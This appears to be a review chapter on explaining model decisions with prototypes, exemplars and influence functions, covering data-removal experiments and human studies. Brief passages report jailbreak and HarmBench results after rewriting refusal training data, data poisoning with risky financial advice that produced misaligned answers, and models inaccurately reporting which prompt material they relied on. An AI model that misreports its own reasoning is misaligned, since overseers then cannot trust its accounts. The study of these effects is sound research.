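In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) built ProtoSurE, a surrogate for language models that classify texts. It splits a text into sentences, encodes them with a separate text encoder and measures each sentence's similarity to a set of prototypes. As in ProtoPNet, the weighted similarities add up to a score for each class. The explanation shows each prototype as its nearest training sentence.

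In one hotel review, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype for cleanliness. Multiplied by a weight of 0.95, that similarity adds 0.87 to the score for "positive". Praise for the staff adds 0.70, and praise for the breakfast adds 0.45.

On average, ProtoSurE gave the same label as the language model 89.6 per cent of the time. But two models can label a review positive for different reasons, one because of the staff and the other because of the breakfast, so matching labels are weak evidence that they reason alike. When Wei and colleagues tried five text encoders, average agreement stayed between 88.8 and 89.5 per cent. The encoder determines which sentences count as similar, so changing it could change the exemplars while barely affecting how often the labels agree.

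ProtoSurE also uses scores for the words that mattered most to the language model. Leaving these out lowered agreement by less than one percentage point. On hotel reviews, 128 training examples were enough for 96.5 per cent agreement, probably because almost any competent classifier gives most hotel reviews the same label.

Wei and colleagues also tested the language models themselves by deleting the review sentences that ProtoSurE ranked highest and measuring how much the models' predictions weakened. The average score was 0.192, compared with 0.138 for the best older method. This is good evidence that ProtoSurE finds the sentences in the review that matter, but it is not evidence about the training sentences displayed beside them, because the language model never compares the review with ProtoSurE's prototypes. Even within the surrogate, the displayed sentence is only the nearest one to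 the prototype, the same mismatch that Koulogeorge and colleagues found in other text classifiers.

### The influence formula

Finding the most important training examples by brute force would take one retraining per example. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics for machine learning in 2017, estimate the result from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training example z on a query z′ as:

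influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is high when the model predicts badly. The training-example gradient, ∇L(z), lists how quickly the loss on z rises as each of the model's weights increases. The query gradient, ∇L(z′), does the same for the query. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights.

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the pull that z exerted on the weights. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian turns this pull into an estimate of how the weights would move without z. They move far in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and only slightly where it rises steeply. Multiplying by the query gradient converts that movement into a change in the loss on the query. Dividing by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the query's loss if z were removed, so a positive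 value means that z supported the output.

For example, a model might have a single weight, θ, and always predict θ. It trains on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and its loss is half the squared error, so the best θ is their mean, 3. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula predicts that removing this example would shift θ by −3/3 = −1, to 2, but retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The estimate improves as the dataset grows. With 1,000 examples, the predicted shift would be within about 0.1 per cent of the true one.

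### What the formula estimates in a large network

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Large networks instead have many solutions that fit the data equally well, and training usually stops before it reaches any of them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions, which leaves the formula undefined. According to a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the original form performs poorly in practice.

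Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative curvature, and add a small constant to its diagonal (damping) so that it always has an inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used this approach.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the repaired formula estimates. They split the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts, and found that three of them account for most of it:

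- Retraining usually starts from random weights, while the formula describes a small move from the finished ones. A network with many good solutions may settle on a different one.
- Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the finished weights, which retraining doesn't have.
- If the original training stopped early, much of the change in a retrained model may come from training for longer and not from the missing example.

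The remaining parts are calculation errors, from treating a curve as a straight line and from solving the equations only approximately. These errors were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks studied. The repaired formula therefore gives a fairly accurate estimate of how the output would change if the finished network got worse at one training example while its weights and other predictions stayed close to what they were. This is different from the question people usually have in mind.

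Bae and colleagues argue that this is still useful, for instance for finding mislabelled examples. They also consider it better than retraining in one respect, because the effect of longer training is only a nuisance to someone studying a single example. But an estimate of how sensitive the finished network is to a document doesn't establish that the model gave an answer because it trained on that document, which is a claim about how training shaped the model.

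Retraining with one example removed is also an imperfect standard. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the result depends heavily on chance differences between training runs, and that it can miss the effect of a group of examples. If twenty documents contain the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model learned it from them collectively.

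### Whether influential examples carry the right property

Sindlinger and colleagues published a controlled test of influence functions in November 2026. They chose a property that a model can learn from text, such as a point of grammar, and split the training corpus into sentences with the property and sentences without it. They trained two models from the same starting weights, one on the whole corpus and the other only on the sentences without the property. If the first model passed a test item and the second failed it, the first had probably learned the answer from the sentences with the property. A good influence method should rank those sentences highly for that item.

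The researchers studied four points of grammar, using pairs of sentences in which only one is correct:

- reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself")
- polarity items ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore")
- word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?")
- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars")

The researchers also studied facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. The models used the 2019 GPT-2 design and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

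They compared three versions of the influence formula that differ in how they handle the Hessian. GradSim leaves it out and compares gradients directly, TrackStar estimates it from how compressed gradients vary together, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer. The baseline was BM25, a standard text-search method that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query and doesn't use the model.

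To focus on the property, the researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table gives the results for the largest models. The fourth column shows how many of the ten sentences ranked highest by the best influence method had the property.

| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, property removed | Top ten with the property | BM25 in comparison |
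|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | better (100%) |
| Polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | at most 51% | worse |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | at most 51% | about the same |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | worse |
| Facts, mixed corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | worse |

K-FAC did best on all four points of grammar. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. GradSim was consistently the weakest. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives, which are a handful of words that a text search can match. It did poorly on facts, partly because of the ranking method. Subtracting the scores for "Paris is in Germany" from those for "Paris is in France" leaves only the word "France" to search for. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

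In most of the combinations tested, sentences with the property had more influence on average than the rest. That is encouraging for research on large groups of examples, but less so for a person who sees only the top few, because for every property except quantifiers, about half or more of the top ten sentences lacked it.

Many of these sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For reflexives, the top ten contained more direct examples when the model had trained on less text, and more of these partial matches when it had trained on more. For the other properties, the amount of text made little difference. So a lower score may mean that the larger model learned from less obvious examples, not that the method failed.

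The cited examples are harder to defend as explanations when the output is a fact. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19 per cent mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", which do not explain why a model names Buenos Aires as the capital of Argentina. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to an adjustment to the formula that favours very short texts.

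When the researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, along with many that mentioned only one, accuracy on facts fell by less than four points. Some supporting sentences probably escaped the filter, and a model can sometimes guess the right name from a list. Even so, the model often got a fact right without the sentences that a person would naturally cite as its source.

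Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The models are small, each ran with only one random seed, and the ranking covered a sample of about five million sentences.

### Removing influential sentences as a group

Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences they knew had a property, then checked the influence scores. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, instead removed the sentences that influence functions had selected. They studied 15 points of grammar in language models with 67 million parameters, trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia.

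For each one, they ranked the sentences by influence, set aside those that directly showed the point of grammar, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. They then retrained the model from the same starting weights, with the remaining data in the same order. For comparison, they also removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

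Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 points of grammar and in all five starting models, with an extra loss of 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points and a median of about 12. It also lowered accuracy more than removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest. The effect was specific to the point of grammar, since removing the sentences selected for one point lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 percentage points, but removing those selected for another lowered it by only 0.3.

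This is the best evidence here that influence functions can find training data that matters. It also shows that such data may not look like a good explanation. Direct examples of a point of grammar made up at most 34.1 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences for that point, and under 19 per cent for 14 of the 15 points. One influential sentence for a test about reflexives after a complex subject was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive but no complex subject.

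The result supports a claim about 60,000 sentences together but is weak evidence about any one of them. Dai and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect. Some of the largest losses were also on grammar that the models had barely learned, where accuracy may depend on fragile patterns.

### Deleting an example and rewriting it

The evidence is much weaker for fine-tuning, in which a model that has already learned from a large corpus trains further on example requests and responses. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention in four open models with one to seven billion parameters. A model abstains when it declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

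They used influence functions to find the 2.5 per cent of fine-tuning examples that should encourage abstention most and the 2.5 per cent that should discourage it most. They then retrained the models after deleting these examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the requests and rewriting the responses. Each time, they made the same change to randomly chosen examples for comparison.

Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the predicted direction. Other weights produced no consistent pattern either. Rewriting the examples' responses as abstentions reliably made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than when random examples were rewritten.

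Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on one model, OLMo2-7B, to study how it refuses harmful requests. The table gives its scores on two safety tests, a set of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards) and HarmBench, where a higher score means a safer model. The unmodified model scored 0.792 on the jailbreak prompts and 0.841 on HarmBench. "Influential" refers to the examples that were supposed to encourage refusal most.

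| Change to the examples | Jailbreaks, influential | Jailbreaks, random | HarmBench, influential | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught the model to refuse did less harm than deleting random ones. Doubling their weight slightly lowered both scores, though it should have made the model safer. Rewriting examples had much larger effects, but not always because the examples were influential. On the jailbreak prompts, rewriting random examples to discourage refusal did almost as much damage as rewriting the influential ones. Rewriting examples to encourage refusal also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

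Saying that an example was responsible for an output normally means that the example, as it was, helped to produce it. Deletion tests that claim, and these examples mostly failed the test. Rewriting tests whether the model would behave differently if the example had taught something else, which can be true even if the original example contributed little. Luo and colleagues are careful to treat influence as a guide to where a change in the data would be effective. A developer can use that information to alter a model's behaviour, but it doesn't justify telling a user that the model answered as it did because of a particular example.

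In July 2026, Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reported a similar result with other ways of selecting examples. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They then removed the 10 or 25 per cent of examples that each method ranked highest. The methods included influence functions and a language model that read and scored every example. For every behaviour except refusal, removing these examples was generally no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top 10 per cent didn't make the model use the phrase less.

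Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these behaviours and that fine-tuning only brought them out. When they fine-tuned it on coding problems alone, the behaviours still appeared, again except for refusal. This would also explain why Dai and colleagues got such different results. Their models started from random weights and had no other source for the grammar, while a fine-tuned model has already been trained on a vast amount of text. If so, there may be no particular fine-tuning examples that caused such a behaviour, and a method that always returns a top-ranked example can't show this.

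In a simpler test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice into 6,000 harmless conversations. The advice made the model give misaligned answers 18.7 per cent of the time. Removing half of the examples at random cut this to 13.9 per cent, and removing the half that influence functions ranked highest cut it to 12.2 per cent. The language model that read the examples found 97.3 per cent of the bad ones, and removing its selection eliminated the misaligned answers. The harmful examples formed a clear group in this test, and reading the data was a much better way to find them than calculating influence.

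### Whether language models themselves reason by cases

Exemplars would be a more natural way to explain a model's answers if the model worked them out from similar cases in its training data. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models do this in arithmetic. A model that has learned the rule for addition should still get sums right when those sums and similar ones are missing from its training data, while a model that relies on similar sums should get them wrong.

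Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, about 10,000 sums. When they trained it on a random 70 per cent of the sums, the model got all the others right. They then arranged the sums in a grid, removed a square of 441 sums around 50 + 50 and trained the model on the rest, over 95 per cent of the total. It answered correctly near the edges of the square but failed towards the middle. The same pattern appeared when they removed squares elsewhere in the grid, and in four other tasks, including addition in base 9 and word problems about chickens and rabbits.

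Writing out the steps changed which sums the model failed on but didn't eliminate the failures. A model that adds digit by digit could solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The second sum needs the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and every sum with that step was in the square of sums removed from training. The model seemed to have learned the individual steps as cases.

Hu and colleagues conclude that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, do arithmetic by cases. They use the phrase to describe a pattern of behaviour, and say explicitly that the model doesn't look up stored examples. The result therefore supports case-based explanations less than the phrase suggests. A network that had fitted a smooth surface to the known sums, without storing any of them, would also make mistakes in the middle of a large gap. When the missing square was only 10 wide, GPT-2 got every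 sum in it right. No single neighbouring sum was necessary, so citing one as the reason for an answer would have been misleading even for this model.

How much the models relied on cases also depended on how they were trained. Hu and colleagues put a short program for addition into the prompt and fine-tuned models to quote and follow it line by line. After training this way on 100 sums of up to five digits, GPT-3.5 added 12-digit numbers with over 95 per cent accuracy. Other researchers had found that small networks can learn a general algorithm for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) if they train for long enough. When Hu and colleagues repeated that experiment with some cases left out of the training data, accuracy on those cases rose late in training but stayed well below accuracy on the training data.

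These models are far weaker than current ones, so the experiments don't settle how a language model does arithmetic today. The later evidence concerns grammar and fits neither description well. Dai and colleagues cite Patil and colleagues (2024), who removed the direct examples of a point of grammar and found that models could still learn it, usually with modest losses. A model that depended on close cases should have done worse. Sindlinger and colleagues made similar removals, and accuracy fell close to chance or below it for three of the four points of grammar, but they had deliberately chosen grammar likely to depend on specific sentences.

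The models in Dai and colleagues' study depended on tens of thousands of specific training sentences, most of which shared only part of the relevant structure. This is closer to learning a pattern from scattered evidence than to comparing a new case with an old one. An explanation that shows two or three exemplars would leave out nearly everything the model learned from.

### Asking a model what it relied on

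A language model's output can also name the source it used. In October 2026, Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested such statements in *Did the Model Use That?* for material supplied in the prompt, such as a user's suggested answer or a retrieved passage. They asked each question four more times without the material. They counted the material as influential if the model gave the answer the material suggested when it was present, but gave that answer at most once in the four attempts without it.

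Nine of eleven leading models cited an influential suggestion as an influence in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, did so in 71 and 55 per cent, but they also cited 65 and 23 per cent of the suggestions that had made no difference. None of the eleven had a balanced accuracy above 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50.

Zhou and colleagues got considerably better results by fine-tuning open models on the models' own answers, after correcting each statement to match the result of the removal test. Balanced accuracy for one model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.49 to 0.86. But when the training covered only user suggestions, the model became worse at reporting its reliance on other kinds of material.

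Checking whether a retrieved case in the prompt shaped the output takes little compute, because it only requires running the model a few more times without that case. Checking an example from the training data requires a new training run, so the corrected statements that this method needs are far harder to collect. There is also little reason to expect that training a model to report what it took from its prompt would make it better at naming the training examples behind an answer.

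## Studies with people: similarity ratings and the detection of errors

A prototype explanation claims that "this looks like that," and people have to judge whether the two look alike. Studies with people can also show whether an explanation helps users notice the model's errors, which is much of the reason for giving one. But these studies can't show what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that an explanation can convince people, or even help them, and still misdescribe the model.

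In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in all. They tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on bird photographs, along with GradCAM and BagNet, which explain a prediction with a heatmap of the important regions. The participants were online workers in the United States who, on average, had heard of machine learning but knew little about it.

The studies used two tasks. In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right or wrong. They did this for ten photographs, five of which the model had misclassified. In the distinction task, they saw four explanations for the same photograph, each supporting a different class, and chose the one they thought was correct. For ProtoPNet, each person did this with four photographs, all of which the network had classified correctly.

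Kim and colleagues simplified the prototype explanations because early versions were too hard. They replaced the species' names with numbers, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds, and removed the similarity scores and weights. For ProtoPNet, participants saw the prototypes of only one or four species instead of all 200. Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matching part of the photograph, from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar).

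### Whether people see the likeness

For ProtoTree, people's ratings had almost no correlation with the network's similarity scores (0.06). However, the boxes people saw were drawn with the network's original code, and Xu-Darme and colleagues found that about half of ProtoTree's boxes in test photographs missed the bird. Someone who compares two patches of branches isn't rating the regions that the network compared. The correlation is a fair measure of the explanations as users see them, but people might agree more with the network if the boxes were accurate.

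ProtoPNet's scores have no common scale across photographs, so Kim and colleagues compared rankings. The rank correlation was −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task, and neither was statistically significant. The *Supplementary material for "HIVE"* treats the lack of a significant negative correlation as evidence of a gap between people's and the network's judgments of similarity. This makes sense only if rank 1 is the prototype with the highest score. People's ratings would then fall as the rank number rose if they agreed with the network.

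Both results therefore lean towards agreement. Kim and colleagues don't give the number of data points, but both p-values (0.49 and 0.12) are what ten points would produce, probably one average rating for each rank. With ten points, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and a study would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about 70 per cent of the time. The results are too weak to show that people and ProtoPNet disagree.

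These results are also poor evidence of agreement. A screenshot of the agreement task includes a note to participants that the pairs run from high to low similarity, although the paper describes a random order. If participants did see the pairs in descending order, their ratings may have followed it, which could explain why the correlation was stronger in that task.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, considered HIVE's four-point ratings unreliable, because people may not agree on what each point means, and its rectangular boxes misleading, because a box can cover much more than the region that scored highly. They outlined that region instead and asked a simpler question. Online workers saw two matches at a time, each pairing a prototype with the part of a photograph it matched, and chose the closer match,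 both or neither. The prototypes were the ones that mattered most in classifying the photograph.

In a separate experiment, workers judged each prototype by itself, based on whether the outlined patch showed a relevant and identifying part of the object. The table shows the results for six prototype networks, averaged over photographs of birds, cars, and wild and domestic cats and dogs.

| Network | Prototypes accepted on their own | Matches accepted |
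|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |

People rejected most matches for every network. The gap between the columns is widest for ProtoTree. Its prototypes usually show something recognisable, but they often match a part of the new photograph that looks different. Choosing clearer prototypes would therefore not be enough to make the explanations convincing.

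Davoodi and colleagues suggest that this is because a network can classify a photograph correctly as long as the photograph is closer to the prototypes of its own class than to those of other classes. If a photograph is at a distance of 3 from the right prototype and 5 from all the others, the network will classify it correctly, even if the photograph and the right prototype look nothing alike. With one prototype per class, TesNet still classified about 88 per cent of the animal photographs correctly, but its matches looked very dissimilar.

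The acceptance rates are probably somewhat too low. Workers were told to select the closer of two pairs, so they may have passed over a reasonable match for a better one. The study also had no matches chosen by people for comparison, which would have shown how often workers accept a good match. The outlines still came from the networks' heatmaps, so some may have been in the wrong place.

Ratings were much higher in a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) compared two prototype networks. One learned its prototypes from unlabelled recordings and then assigned them to diagnoses, while the other learned them from labelled recordings, as ProtoPNet does. In both, each prototype is a one-second segment of a real recording with the relevant diagnosis.

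Seven final-year medical students judged explanations for 20 recordings, five for each of four diagnoses, without knowing which network had produced which explanation. They found 82.9 per cent of the first network's matches convincing, compared with 67.9 per cent of the second's. They also accepted 91.4 per cent of the first network's prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4 per cent of the second's. Both differences had a p-value of 0.0156, the lowest the test can give with seven people, because all seven rated the first network higher on average. They agreed much less about individual recordings, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

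The students preferred the examples from the less accurate network, which had an average score of 0.881 across diagnoses, against 0.900 for the other. The score is the probability that a network ranks a recording with a diagnosis above one without it. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels favours patterns that separate the diagnoses well, even when those patterns come from less typical recordings.

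These ratings show little about what the networks relied on. Song and colleagues excluded recordings with other, potentially confounding abnormalities and used only those that both networks had diagnosed correctly. The exemplar and the new recording therefore always had the same diagnosis, usually in a clear form. Two clear cases of the same heart condition will look alike to a medical student whatever the similarity score depends on.

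### Why "similar" has no single answer

People's judgements of similarity can depend on which of two things comes first, as the psychologist Amos Tversky showed in *Features of Similarity* (1977). In one of his experiments, nearly everyone preferred the statement "North Korea is similar to China" to "China is similar to North Korea". Human judgement is therefore not a fixed standard, although studies of this kind treat it as one when they compare a network with it.

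Tversky explained this by treating each object as a set of features. In his model, the similarity of a to b is

similarity(a, b) = θ f(shared) − α f(only in a) − β f(only in b)

where f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. If people pay more attention to the thing they are describing, α is larger than β. Suppose that bird a has four equally prominent features and bird b has seven, that they share three, and that θ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The similarity of a to b is then 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, but the similarity of b to a is 3 − 4 − 0.25 = −1.25.

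People's judgments of similarity also depend on the other options. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent chose Hungary. Poland and Hungary were both communist at the time, which drew attention to politics, while pairing Sweden with Norway drew attention to geography.

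ProtoPNet bases its similarity score on the distance between two vectors, which is the same in both directions and doesn't change when the display includes other species. People's judgements can vary in both ways, so no single set of distances could reproduce all of them. The setting of a study can therefore change the ratings people give. HIVE's agreement task showed the prototypes of one species and its distinction task showed those of four, so people may have rated similar matches differently in the two tasks even if they were careful.

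People also disagree with one another about similarity. A birdwatcher may compare the bars on the wings while a beginner compares colours. Even with photographs of everyday objects, people asked to pick the odd one out of three differ so much that the best possible prediction would be right only about two-thirds of the time.

A low correlation with human ratings therefore depends partly on who the raters were and what they were asked. Explanations that people find absurd are still flawed, because users will read "looks like" in the ordinary sense. But a claim that people find two things similar is incomplete unless it specifies which people, what they compared, and for what purpose.

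### Noticing a wrong prediction

In HIVE's agreement task, people accepted 53.6 per cent of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions. They judged 60 per cent of all its predictions correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With ProtoTree, they did no better than guessing. Trouble understanding decision trees doesn't explain this, since they correctly answered 86.5 per cent of the questions about a simple tree for classifying fruit.

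Kim and colleagues attribute people's acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, a tendency to believe a prediction once it comes with an explanation. That may be right, but the study can't establish it, because no group saw the predictions without explanations. It may also be reasonable to expect a model to be right most of the time. This ProtoPNet classified 79.9 per cent of the test photographs correctly, but half of the predictions in the task were wrong. People's average confidence in the wrong ones was 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 4, not significantly different from the neutral value of 2.5.

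In the distinction task, people chose among four explanations and picked the right one 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8 per cent of the time with ProtoTree, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Judging by visible likeness alone, people shown ProtoPNet's explanations chose a different species from the network almost half the time. The result does not measure whether people can detect ProtoPNet's mistakes, because the network had classified every photograph in this task correctly.

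People used the explanations as intended. On average, they gave a similarity rating of 2.9 to prototypes of the species they chose and 2.1 to prototypes of the species they rejected. Their mistakes probably came less from misunderstanding "this looks like that" than from seeing similarities that differed from those the network had scored.

HIVE also includes an unplanned test of how examples affect people when the model doesn't use them. In extra versions of the heatmap studies, Kim and colleagues added three photographs of the predicted class to each explanation. The table shows the results for birds.

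| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| GradCAM with examples | 83.2% | 63.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| BagNet with examples | 83.6% | 55.6% |

The examples made people more likely to accept right predictions and slightly less likely to accept wrong ones, although neither classifier compares a new photograph with these examples. The examples presumably helped by showing people what the predicted species looks like, so that they could check the answer themselves. Examples can therefore improve a user's decisions without describing anything the model did, much like the random highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment.

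People accepted fewer wrong predictions with ProtoPNet than with either heatmap, even when the heatmaps came with examples. But the networks made different mistakes, and some mistakes are easier to spot, so the difference may not be due to the explanations.

Although people were poor at spotting errors, they valued explanations. On average across all 19 studies, they would switch to a model without explanations for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for education, only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate. For high-risk uses, such as driving, it had to be 10.9 points more accurate. After they learned how they had done in the tasks, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5. Several said they had expected to do better.

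### Predicting what a model will do

Davoodi and colleagues obtained a much more favourable result when they asked people to guess a network's answer from its explanation. Workers saw the ten prototypes with the highest scores for a photograph, each labelled with the number of its species or car model, and guessed which class the network had chosen. They were right 96.0 per cent of the time for ProtoPNet, 92.9 per cent for TesNet and 89.9 per cent for Deformable ProtoPNet, but only 48.8 per cent for ProtoPool.

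The task differed from HIVE's distinction task because each prototype came with a class number and a relative score, and the instructions explained that the network chooses according to how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. A worker could therefore ignore the pictures and count the class numbers. If seven of the ten prototypes belonged to species 45, the answer was probably species 45. ProtoPool's poor result fits this account. Its classes share prototypes, so each prototype came with three class numbers, which made counting much less useful.

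Participants' high accuracy shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's arithmetic when the explanation displays it. HIVE removed the similarity scores and left people only the pictures to compare, and their accuracy was far lower. People understand the arithmetic, which was already easy to state exactly, but how the encoder computes similarity remains unclear to them.

Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the network gave the same answer when they kept its ten highest-scoring prototypes and discarded the rest. Most of ProtoPNet's decisions passed this check, but only 12 per cent of ProtoPool's did. The check is weaker than the sufficiency test of Soria and colleagues because it tests only one alternative to the discarded prototypes' real scores.

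In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) asked people to predict failures instead of labels. They studied an agent that drives a car in a simple racing game. A network wrapped around the trained agent chooses actions by comparing the current scene with a prototype scene for each type of action, such as accelerating or turning left. They developed a way to select the prototypes automatically, whereas earlier versions relied on people to pick them.

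Two groups of 25 people rated how likely the car was to drive safely in each of 20 scenes. Ten scenes came from the ordinary game, and the agent handled all of them. The other ten contained new types of road and red obstacles, and the agent failed in all of them. One group saw the prototypes, while the other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available.

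Both groups gave similar ratings to the ordinary scenes. In the unfamiliar scenes, the group with prototypes was more likely to expect trouble, while the group without prototypes tended to overestimate safety. This is the best evidence among these studies that exemplars can help people anticipate errors, but Vamshi and Yang report it only in graphs, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge. The sentence about millions of simulations may also have made the group without prototypes more confident.

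The study doesn't show how the prototypes helped. Every unfamiliar scene ended in failure and every ordinary one was safe, so people could do well by noticing that a scene looked unlike the prototypes, without knowing which prototype the agent had matched or how it chose its action. Showing people what a model learned from could be a useful warning in itself, but it wouldn't help them catch mistakes in familiar scenes, which the study didn't include.

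### Whole cases and perceived fairness

An older kind of explanation shows a complete past case. An insurance company might tell an applicant about a previous customer of the same age and with similar driving habits who had an accident the following year. In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) compared this style with three others, using invented decisions about matters such as loans and insurance. The other styles showed how much each factor counted, which changes would have altered the decision, or how people in the same demographic groups had fared.

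When each participant saw only one style of explanation, the type of decision affected their sense of fairness more than the style did. Participants who saw several styles tended to judge the case-based explanations less fair. Some objected in general to being judged by what other people had done, which is especially obvious when an explanation compares them with a single stranger.

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) adapted the same four styles to predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. More than 160 online workers took part, and they too considered the case-based explanations less fair. Dodge later opposed such explanations more generally in a position paper, *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (2022).

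A low fairness rating doesn't necessarily count against an explanation. If a system judges defendants by their resemblance to other people, an explanation that makes readers uneasy about this may be more accurate than one that reassures them. Dodge, Liao and colleagues found that different styles of explanation exposed different fairness problems. The decisions in the 2018 study were invented, so there was no model whose reasoning the explanations could have misrepresented. The ratings measure how acceptable people find case-based explanations and provide no evidence about their accuracy.

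Research on case-based reasoning systems, which solve a new problem by retrieving a similar past case and reusing its solution, has produced a more favourable result. In *Cases Are King* (2023), Gates, Leake and Wilkerson studied how people respond when such a system presents the cases behind its answer, and their findings supported the field's long-standing belief in cases as explanations. The displayed case supplied the answer, so there is no doubt that it played a part in the decision, although people may still disagree with the system about how similar it is to the new problem. The result can't be applied to a neural network whose exemplars come from a separate search.

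### The argument from human cognition

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argued that researchers should use prototypes much more to explain models that work on tables of data, such as lending or medical records. They argue mainly from psychology. Rosch found that people classify things by comparing them with typical examples, so an explanation by prototypes should fit the way people already think, whereas lists of feature weights require slow mental arithmetic. Karolczak and Stefanowski also cite a study in which people preferred examples to feature weights for images, text and audio.

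They add that prototypes can prompt people to be critical. If a prototype doesn't match a user's own idea of a typical case, the mismatch should be jarring enough to make the user examine the prediction carefully. For example, a loan officer who sees that a model links financial risk to a range of applicant ID numbers will realise at once that something is wrong.

People can catch errors this way only if the mismatch is visible. A headlight in an explanation of a bird would alert most people, but users could not see the compression traces that misled ProtoPNet. Participants in HIVE often accepted wrong predictions even when they could examine every match. Quick recognition makes an exemplar easy to understand, but it can also make people stop checking too soon when a match looks right.

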